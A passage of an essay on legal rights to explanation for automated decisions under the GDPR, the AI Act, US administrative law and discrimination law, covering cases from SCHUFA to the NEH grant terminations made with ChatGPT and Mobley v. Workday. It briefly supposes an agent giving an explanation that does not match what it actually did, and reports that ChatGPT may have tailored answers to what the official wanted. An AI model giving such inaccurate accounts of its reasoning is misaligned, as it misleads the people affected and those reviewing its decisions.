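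Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or on consent, they must let the person give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

Article 15, the right of access, lets people ask any *controller* (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) what data it holds on them. For Article 22 decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also requires the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences for the person.

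Credit agencies could avoid explaining a refusal by saying that they only calculate a score and the lender decides, while the lender could say that it doesn't know how the score was calculated. In the German case, SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency, had given an unsuccessful loan applicant a score and an outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that the lender made the decision. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it to conclude, refuse or end a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise the person could not get an explanation, because the company that owed it would not have the information.

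For CK this meant that she could put her question to the scoring firm, which knew the answer. The ruling also matters for AI agents. Suppose the applicant's flat were in Vienna and the landlord tapped "confirm" on every refusal the agent suggested. Under SCHUFA, the applicant would have a good argument that the agent's recommendation was already the decision, even if the landlord said that a human had decided. How strongly a person has to rely on a machine before the ruling applies is a question of fact, and it would not apply to a landlord who really did read both payslips.

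The third condition deserved more attention, but the CJEU assumed that CK's case met Article 22 without examining the point. It is at least debatable whether being refused a €10 phone contract affects someone as significantly as a legal decision would. Lawyers can cite the facts to show how small a qualifying decision might be, but they cannot cite the case as a ruling that this refusal qualified. Refusing somebody a home looks much more likely to meet the condition.

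### Whether the right existed at all

The phrase "right to explanation" appears nowhere in the GDPR's articles. Recital 71, part of the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017, largely on this basis, that the GDPR creates no such right. Article 22 lists the safeguards a person gets, and explanation is not among them. The European Parliament had proposed including it in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the preamble, so the omission looks deliberate. They also pointed out that Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as two other articles about what companies must tell people when they collect or obtain data, which is usually before any decision. They therefore read it as requiring only a general description.

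Selbst and Powles based their answer on the provision's purpose. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it is meaningful to the person who asks for it, and that she asks in order to use her other rights. A description too vague to help her contest a refusal would therefore not be meaningful.

The CJEU agreed with them. It noted the matching words in the other articles, but held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people express a view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. It therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges used recital 71 to interpret the article, which is the ordinary use of a recital, so Wachter and colleagues were right about the recital's status even though they were wrong about the outcome.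 Their warning that the right would be narrow has held up better, since the right still depends on Article 22's conditions and trade secrets can still limit it.

### What the firm has to say

The judgment's central requirement is that the controller explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let the person understand which of her data the controller used. The controller must provide it even if the system is complicated.

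Simply sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not a concise or intelligible enough explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step of the process. This shortens the Vienna expert's list, since CK has no automatic right to the formula. It also prevents firms from complying the easy way, by sending a customer 40 pages she cannot follow.

The word "actually" may be the most important one for AI agents, because it excludes an account that sounds plausible but does not match what the system did. If the landlord's agent writes the applicant a paragraph about affordability, but the real cause was that the agent never opened a payslip, the landlord has not explained the principles actually applied. With a language model, the landlord may not know whether the paragraph is true. The judgment makes no exception for that, so someone who deploys a system whose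 decisions they cannot explain takes a legal risk with every refusal.

Checking the truth of an explanation is harder, and here CK got only part of what the Vienna court had hoped for. That court feared that a firm could send false information without anyone noticing. The CJEU replied that people can use the general right of access to check their personal data, including profiles that a company has created about them. CK could therefore ask for the bad profile as well as the good score, and the firm would have to explain the difference. But the judges did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores, the only item that would have let her test the rule independently.

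### An explanation that fails and one that might pass

Suppose a scoring firm starts each customer at 40 points, adds one point for every €50 of monthly income and five for every year at the current address, and subtracts 15 for each unpaid bill in the past two years. The phone operator accepts anyone with at least 80 points.

A customer earns €2,000, moved a year ago and has one unpaid bill on file. Her score is 40 + 40 + 5 − 15 = 70, so the operator turns her down. The operator could tell her, "We gave equal weighting to your income, your address and your payment history." This would almost certainly not satisfy her right to an explanation, because it doesn't tell her what the operator believes about her or why her score was too low. It is also misleading, because the three facts changed her score by 40, 5 and −15 points.

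The firm could instead send her the rule, *score* = 40 + *income*/50 + 5 × *years* − 15 × *bills*. It is unclear whether that would be enough for a formula this short, because the judgment is about complex formulas, and a customer who received this one with her own figures filled in could do the sum. Real scorecards can have dozens of factors, many with cut-off points, and sending one of those without any explanation would not be enough.

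A better answer names the three facts, gives her values and score, and adds what would have changed the result:

| If this had been different | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid bill | 85 | Accepted |
| Income of €2,500 instead of €2,000 | 80 | Accepted |
| Three years at her address instead of one | 80 | Accepted |

The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept something like this table for profiling like CK's, and find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes such information as potentially appropriate. Neither the judgment nor the press release requires it.

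The idea has an academic history. Wachter and Mittelstadt, the same critics who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, proposed it with the computer scientist Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without companies having to publish their algorithms. To find a counterfactual for a person with data *x*, their method searches for altered data *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

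λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f* is the scoring system and *y′* is the score the person needed. The first part is large when the altered person still misses that score, and a high λ gives a miss more weight. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered person is from the real one. For each fact, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide the change by how much that fact typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation) and add up the results. This stops a change of €500 from counting as 500 times larger than a change of one year.

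Suppose that incomes in the example typically vary by €500, time at an address by four years, and unpaid bills by one. Raising the customer's income by €500 is then a distance of 500/500 = 1, and removing the unpaid bill is also a distance of 1. Adding two years at her address is a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, so the method picks that change. The customer would learn that she would have got the contract if she had moved to her address two years earlier.

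That explanation is true but nearly useless to her. If the unpaid bill belonged to the previous tenant, she needs to hear about the bill, because she can prove it isn't hers and ask for a new decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell saw this problem and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest. The judgment indirectly supports this, because she has a right to understand which of her data the firm used, and if it mentioned only her address, she wouldn't know it had used the bill.

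The scoring firm knows the 70, but the 80 may be the phone operator's own threshold. In that case, one company has to give the other its number before the table can be produced.

### Secrets go to a judge first

Dun & Bradstreet argued throughout in its defence that its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps on its owner's part. The weights in a credit score can plausibly meet all three conditions. The score would be worth less if competitors could copy the weights, or if customers could learn exactly which facts to make look better.

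Austrian law, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, since a country cannot decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy. A controller that thinks the required information contains trade secrets, or protected data about other people, must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may order full or partial disclosure, but it should not withhold everything from her.

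This is a gain for the customer because it takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it, but the size of that gain is less certain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on an academic consumer-law blog, notes that consumers still have no direct right to the weightings and calls the ruling a first step. The Vienna court had also asked what minimum information a person must receive when the judge sees more than she does. The CJEU treated this as part of its general answer about balancing, so the national courts will have to work out the minimum. Meanwhile, a customer may have to trust a judge who has read a document that the customer has not. That is still better than trusting the firm, because the judge can compare the document with the explanation the customer received.

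The procedure is also out of proportion to most of the decisions it covers, since few people will litigate for five years over €10 a month. The same post describes a newer route for borrowers, in Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. If a lender's credit check *involves* automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation and a human review. EU countries have had to apply their national rules under the directive since November 2026. These rules help people who apply for credit, and an ordinary monthly phone contract may not count as credit.

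### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains its own right to explanation. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing trade association Leaseurope, confirms that the category includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness.

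Under Article 86, a person may ask for an explanation if a deployer made a decision about them based on such a system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They ask the deployer, not the company that built the system. The deployer must clearly explain the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

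Article 86 differs from the GDPR right in two useful ways. It covers decisions that a human made with an AI's help, so a recruiter who reads a score and then rejects the candidate cannot avoid explaining the decision by saying that a human made it. It also gives people someone different to ask, since CK could ask the scoring firm after SCHUFA how it had reached her score, but under Article 86 she could ask the phone operator what it had done with that score.

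The right in Article 86 also has gaps. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide for deployers on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, describes the right as cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR, but the last paragraph of Article 86 limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. The right applies only to AI, and the Act's definition excludes programs that just execute rules written entirely by people. If somebody at the scoring firm had set the weights in the example by hand, the GDPR would apply but Article 86 probably would not. Annex III does not mention private lettings, so the applicant would have to argue that an agent comparing her pay with a minimum is evaluating her creditworthiness. That argument might succeed, but this is far from certain.

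### A right in force with almost nothing to apply to

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most coverage of it was about delays. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the main rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

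On the wording of the Act, the right to explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus does not change it.

It is much harder to find anyone who could use it. One obstacle is that Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6, the rule that makes listed systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A claimant could answer that the annex is already part of the Act and that its list is clear enough to use without Article 6. But Article 6 also exempts some listed systems, so until it applies, a deployer cannot say for certain which ones are covered.

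The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, its operators, including deployers, come under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. For Annex III systems, the date is 2 December 2027. Read literally, Article 111 therefore frees the deployer of any Annex III system in use today from Article 86 until at least then.

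A court could read the exemption more narrowly. The preamble to the Omnibus describes it as a grace period for products, under which more units of an existing model can be sold without new requirements or certification. A judge might conclude that it was not meant to suspend an individual's right. But the exemption's wording is broad, so Article 86 will probably have no effect before 2 December 2027. Even then it would cover only new or significantly redesigned systems. A bank that installed a credit-scoring model in 2025 and does not change its design could remain exempt indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not been redesigned.

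The delay also postpones the rules that would make the right usable: the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, the duty of providers to give deployers instructions, and the Act's logging duties. So even if a court held that Article 86 already binds deployers, a rejected applicant might not know to ask for an explanation, and the deployer might not have the information to give one.

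### Proposed changes to the GDPR

For now, people like CK depend on the GDPR, and the EU is also rewriting parts of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. One change would have clarified that a company can count automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision instead. This would have made automating decisions easier without directly removing the explanation that Article 15 requires.

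The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, resisted the proposal. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and that negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. EDRi's finding concerns an early draft, and the Commission's version could return during those negotiations. Until the EU adopts a final text, Article 22 remains as it was when CK won.

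A less noticed change might matter more to outsiders. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, and that its announcement leaves open how far this would go. The right to an explanation is part of the right of access. The Commission's original proposal would have let companies refuse people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. Preparing a lawsuit is one of the best reasons to want an explanation, but a company could argue that asking for one for that purpose is an abuse.

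### Who is left out

The neighbour whose water the agent cut off gets very little from these rules. He could argue from the wording of Article 22 alone that it covers him, since booking the plumber was an automated decision that affected him. But the article's preamble refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and the agent evaluated nothing about him. Two days without water may not be a significant enough effect either. Even if he won on both points, he would be entitled to an explanation of how the agent used his personal data, but the problem was that the agent had confused his house with another.

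He might do better with the ordinary right of access, which does not require a decision. It covers any personal data about him that a controller holds and, if the data did not come from him, whatever the controller knows about where it came from. The CJEU has held in an earlier case that information can relate to a person through its effect on them. If the "14" in the landlord's booking counts as information about the neighbour, the landlord would have to tell him that it came from an old invoice, which is most of what he wants to know. Counting it that way is a stretch, and he would first have to find out that he should ask the landlord.

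Article 86 is no better for bystanders. It covers only people who were subject to a decision, and it expressly excludes one item in Annex III, safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. When those systems fail, they are likely to hurt people who were not subject to any decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority may investigate, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to an explanation.

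Most organisations have no right to an explanation either. The GDPR protects natural persons, so a small plumbing company refused a phone contract because of the same kind of score could not have brought CK's case. Its owner might have a claim if the score used her personal data. The AI Act's entry on credit scoring is also limited to natural persons, so the company would have to rely on whatever the phone operator chose to tell it.

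Some people harmed by a decision also have no right to an explanation. If CK had wanted the phone for her elderly father, the refusal would have left him without it too, but the firm had profiled only her. And if a human decision-maker seriously weighs an automated score against other evidence, the decision may be neither solely automated nor draw strongly on the score. The rejected customer can still get a copy of her data under the GDPR, but she would need Article 86 to get the reasons for the refusal, and the company can answer that its system is older than the rules.

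## Grants ended with ChatGPT: the reasons a public body must give

Public bodies have less freedom than companies to withhold their reasons. Courts in the United States, Britain and the EU required officials to explain their decisions long before the GDPR, and the duty applies whether or not a computer was used. A good test of this duty began in April 2025, when officials in Washington ended more than 1,400 grants after asking ChatGPT about many of them.

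### One question, more than a thousand times

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and research. Experts review each application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff rated the agency's existing grants for such connections. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's executive office. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or grant-making.

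The fullest account of what they did is the opinion by the federal judge who heard the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). Fox gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to the president's orders and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

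| Grant | ChatGPT's explanation for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It preserves and celebrates historic architecture and culture |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A history of how plastics companies changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
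| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | It covers an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |

The judge picked many of her examples to show how incoherent ChatGPT's answers could be, and nobody worked out what share of the answers made sense. The explanation about plastics also exceeded the limit, at roughly 175 characters. DOGE flagged 1,057 grants as DEI in this way and ended them.

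ChatGPT said "Yes" to a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. It said "No" to a reading programme for veterans in West Texas because that programme "focuses on veterans". Together, the two answers suggest that the Chinese American project would have passed if it had been about veterans in general, though the comparison is rough because the projects also differed in other ways.

### A letter with somebody else's name on it

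DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed the name of NEH's acting chair at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency's official system. They told grantees that their grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that there were "several reasonable causes" for ending it. As an example, they wrote that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. Grantees could write to the acting chair, but only with urgent questions.

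The letter did not mention ChatGPT, DOGE or DEI. Nothing in it was about the recipient's own project, so a historian of plastics and a museum of metalwork received the same reasons. One of those reasons appears to have been untrue, since DOGE had not looked into whether any particular grantee had broken the terms of a grant.

Writing to the acting chair, Michael McDonald, would not have helped much. Nobody had told him about ChatGPT. He had urged DOGE to spare projects whose "DEI rationale" showed no connection with DEI, but he said the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him.

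The phrase about priorities echoed a federal rule that lets agencies end grants that no longer serve their priorities, to the extent the law allows. That rule became a weaker defence in July 2026, when a judge in Boston barred the administration from using it to make billions of dollars in cuts, in a lawsuit by 23 states (Casey, 2026, *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause to make huge funding cuts*, Associated Press). She later refused to suspend her judgment, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

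### From 27 documents to 3,700

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued in May 2025. In July the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) suspended the terminations for the Authors Guild's proposed class of grantees because it found that the grantees were likely to win. The court did not yet know about ChatGPT's role in the terminations.

The government then produced 27 documents as the complete basis for its decision. They all came from NEH, and none showed who had chosen the grants or how. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2025) found in December that this record was "far from complete" and that the government had not searched everyone's files in good faith. She gave it until 16 January 2026 to produce the rest and until 30 January to make four officials available for questioning under oath (*The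 Authors Guild v. NEH*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT more than eight months after the letters.

The record was still incomplete, because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app, and some messages had been deleted automatically. The judge declined to penalise the government for this, partly because the grantees had won without the messages. Someone with less evidence could lose a case because similar messages were missing.

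### Judging an agency by the reasons it gave

American law has a standard procedure for finding out whether a federal agency had good reasons. It comes mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and has three parts:

1. The agency gives the court the *administrative record*, which must include everything its decision-makers directly or indirectly considered.
2. The court asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". It does not ask whether it would have decided the same way. It checks whether the agency examined the relevant data, considered the important aspects of the problem and gave a satisfactory explanation for its choice.
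3. The court considers only the grounds on which the agency relied when it acted, and ignores better ones that its lawyers think of later.

The third part is the *Chenery* rule, under which a court can uphold a public body's decision only on grounds the body itself used. In the original case, the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company profit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. It said that established court decisions on fairness required the refusal. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its experience of reorganisations justified the refusal, but the Court would not consider this because the Commission had not relied on it, and sent the case back. The Commission then made the same decision again on the basis of its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it.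 So the rule gets people an honest account and a fresh decision, but the new decision may be just as bad for them.

In the grant case, McMahon applied this rule before the final ruling. She ordered the government to hand over more documents because the record lacked its real reasons, so she could not compare them with the stated ones.

### What the court decided, and what it left open

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to end NEH grants. It had ended them because of the views it thought they expressed and their association with the Biden administration, which violated the First Amendment. It had also used race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end, which violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

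McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025) reported that the judge in an earlier case about medical research grants called the government's directives "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered some of the funding restored. The Supreme Court then suspended the part of that order about the grants, and the justice who cast the deciding vote thought such claims probably belonged in a different court. McMahon could give the grantees everything they asked for on constitutional grounds, so she left the question open. Lawyers therefore cannot cite her ruling as authority for the claim that a chatbot's one-line answer fails the duty to give reasons.

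They can cite the ruling on who is responsible for the chatbot. The government argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's "Yes". This resembles the argument that a landlord is responsible for the decision to hand repairs to an agent.

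The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and send every affected grantee written notice of her ruling, but she did not order it to pay out the money immediately. Her 143-page ruling gave the grantees a proper explanation after 13 months.

### Adequate reasons in England and the EU

English law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, but fairness often requires them. In *Doody* (1993), four prisoners serving life sentences wanted to know how the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum time each would spend in prison. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that he had to tell them what the judges had recommended and explain any departure from it. Without this information, the prisoners could not tell whether they had grounds to challenge his decision.

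*South Bucks v Porter* (2004) sets the standard that reasons must meet. A planning inspector had allowed a Romany woman in poor health to go on living on protected land, and the local council challenged his reasons, which the court found adequate. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can understand why the decision-maker decided as they did and how they resolved the main points in dispute. Reasons can be brief, and a challenger must show that a defect in them caused real prejudice.

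The right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, hear people before deciding against them, and let them see their own files. National authorities owe similar duties when they apply EU law. The reasons must be clear enough for the person to decide whether to sue and for a court to review the decision. The institution should normally give them with the decision, and if it gave none, it usually cannot fix this by explaining itself in court.

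DOGE's letter would do badly on either standard. Its English is clear, but no grantee could have learned from it why DOGE ended one project and kept another.

### Whether the one-line answers were reasons

The answers on the spreadsheet were at least about particular projects, and a short answer can be an adequate reason. "You did not file the financial report due on 1 March" fits within 120 characters, and it would be adequate if it were true and the rules allowed NEH to end a grant for it. The answer about Roman law is just as short, but it gives a fact about the project and a verdict with no reason connecting them. Nobody had said what counted as DEI or why a link to it justified taking back a grant. Congress had in fact told NEH to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that had "traditionally been underrepresented".

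It is also doubtful that ChatGPT's answers were the agency's reasons. The law gave the NEH's chair the power to decide on grants, and the chair never adopted the answers and disagreed with several of them. DOGE did adopt them, which is why McMahon could hold them against the government, but being responsible for the answers does not make them good reasons.

The answers are much better as evidence, because they show that DOGE was sorting grants by their connection with DEI and that people used answers even when they were incoherent. The prompt is even better evidence, because it shows what the person who wrote it was looking for. Neither is good evidence of why ChatGPT said "Yes", since a model's stated reasons can differ from what actually led to its answer. Fox made this problem worse by asking for the verdict first. A language model produces its text in order, so unless ChatGPT reasoned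 in hidden text beforehand, it produced the "Yes" before any of the explanation.

ChatGPT's answers also affected the outcome less than they appear to. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. If it flagged 1,057 as DEI, it ended roughly 420 without that label, so fewer than one in ten unflagged grants survived. This is only approximate, because the figures come from different documents. But McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and a grantee who got a "No" from ChatGPT would probably have lost the money anyway. For many grantees, an honest explanation would have been that the previous administration had awarded the grant and DOGE was keeping hardly any of those.

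### A plausible rationale for anything

The *Chenery* rule matters more now that rationales are so easy to produce. If a court had asked for individual reasons in 2015, an agency would have needed weeks to invent 1,400 of them, and some would probably have contradicted each other. A language model could write them in an afternoon from the same spreadsheet. Each could be polite and specific and cite a lawful criterion, such as overlap with another project, and many might pass for intelligible and adequate. Under *Chenery* they would still fail as a defence, because the agency did not rely on them when it ended the grants.

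Government lawyers offered new reasons in court, including merit and reducing waste. McMahon found no evidence that merit had played a meaningful role, and she pointed out that a project's connection with race or sex does not show whether it is wasteful.

However, the "DEI rationales" would have satisfied a rule about timing, because Fox generated them before he sent the letters. He testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why [a] grant may relate to DEI", which sounds more like looking for support than asking an open question. American law also requires an agency's reasons to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary had said the question would help to enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that he had decided to add it before he found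 that reason.

If an official used a language model, checking this requires a log. The official could have asked the same question ten times and kept only the answer that suited the decision, and the file would look impeccable unless it included the other nine. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and answered accordingly. That is plausible, but she cited no test of it. Someone could run the descriptions again with a more neutral prompt, or ask why each project does *not* relate to DEI, and see how many answers change. The test would need the same version of the model, and companies regularly withdraw old versions.

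### Teachers who could not check their scores

In two older cases, systems gave people a score or a warning flag with no written rationale. The Houston school district used software made by SAS to rate teachers by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with other pupils in Texas. The district wanted to remove most of the teachers the software rated ineffective. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, so teachers could see their scores but not recalculate them.

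In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal judge considered whether this denied teachers due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Teachers with a contract have a property interest in their jobs. The judge compared them to air traffic controllers the government had fired over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, and an appeals court had held that the controllers should have had a chance to test them independently.

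The teachers had a similar problem. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the district admitted that errors happened. But it would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which was expensive and could change everyone else's score. The judge concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and allowed this claim to go to trial.

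The judge did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The case settled that October. The teachers never got an explanation, but the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

The judge rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. The district needed only a rational connection between the scores and a legitimate aim, and courts applying this test may accept reasons that nobody had at the time. A language model could produce reasons that pass such a test almost indefinitely. The demand for a score that teachers can check is much harder to meet with text alone. A teacher with the formula and the data could recalculate a score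 and get the same number, but a grantee who repeats Fox's prompt today may get a different answer and learn little about the first one.

### A secret model for finding fraud

The Dutch system SyRI combined data from many government databases to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud, and sent risk reports on them to the authorities. A report could start an investigation but did not itself cut off anyone's benefits. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

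In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was proportionate. The government had not given the judges enough information to establish how complex the model was. They objected that the legislation did not show which facts could lead to a report or how the model was verified, and that it did not require anyone to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The court did not require the government to publish the model, and it did not say exactly what information would have been enough.

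That last objection covers more people than a duty to give reasons would. Someone an inspector visited was effectively the subject of a decision. But the system also handled the data of residents it never produced a report on, and they too had no way of knowing.

The grant case also involved people like this. Lee Jasperse, who teaches at the University of Chicago, lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from the NEH. He could at least join the lawsuit, but a visitor to a museum that had to cancel an exhibition would have been a bystander, like the neighbour without water.

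Freedom-of-information laws suit bystanders better, because anyone can ask a public body for its records without being the subject of a decision. But a bystander has to know which body to ask, and that body may deny that the law applies to it. When a watchdog group asked DOGE for records under the US Freedom of Information Act, the government refused, arguing that DOGE only gives advice and is not an "agency". The dispute went to the Supreme Court. McMahon found that DOGE had by then overruled the head of one agency and ended more than 1,400 of its grants.

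## Job applicants screened by a vendor's software: notices and stated reasons in US law

American public bodies usually have to give reasons for their decisions, but a private employer can generally reject a job applicant without explanation or never reply. Some applicants who suspect that software turned them down have therefore sued the companies that sell it. Derek Mobley is suing Workday for discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold for the right to see and correct what it tells employers about them.

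### More than a hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes some of these applications. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, by his account, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Unum, an insurer, rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

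Mobley knew Workday was involved because its platform took his applications, but he could not see what its software had done with them. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He relied on federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. His surviving federal claims are for *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral shuts out a protected group more than others. He has to identify the practice, show a significant disparity and prove that the practice caused it. None of this requires anyone to explain a particular rejection, so he could win on statistics without learning why Unum turned him down.

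### How a software company can be an employer's agent

These laws mainly bind employers, and Workday was never going to employ Mobley. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, but in July she let most of a revised one go ahead. Her argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company can be such an agent if employers hand it a function they traditionally perform themselves.
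3. Rejecting candidates, or moving them on to an interview, is a function of this kind.
4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed this function to Workday.

"Agent" here is the legal term and refers to Workday the company, not its software. Lin contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet company, which takes no part in choosing whom to hire when an employer uses its product to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over 40. She also asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know, and on Workday's reading of the law, the vendor would not be liable either.

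At this stage Lin had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Workday's software rejected anyone. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended this result.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the federal employment regulator had supported Mobley, citing guidance that it later deleted. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the ruling holds without the guidance, because the statutes themselves cover agents and "agent" has its ordinary common-law meaning. However, a common-law agent must be subject to the principal's control, and an employer cannot inspect how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that employers can still switch features off, override individual results or end the contract, and that a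 right of control counts even if nobody uses it.

That seems persuasive, but it leaves applicants a fairly narrow path. The more closely an employer configures the software, the more it looks like Lin's spreadsheet, but if the employer leaves everything to the vendor, it is harder to say that the employer controls the vendor.

### Finding out whose software it was

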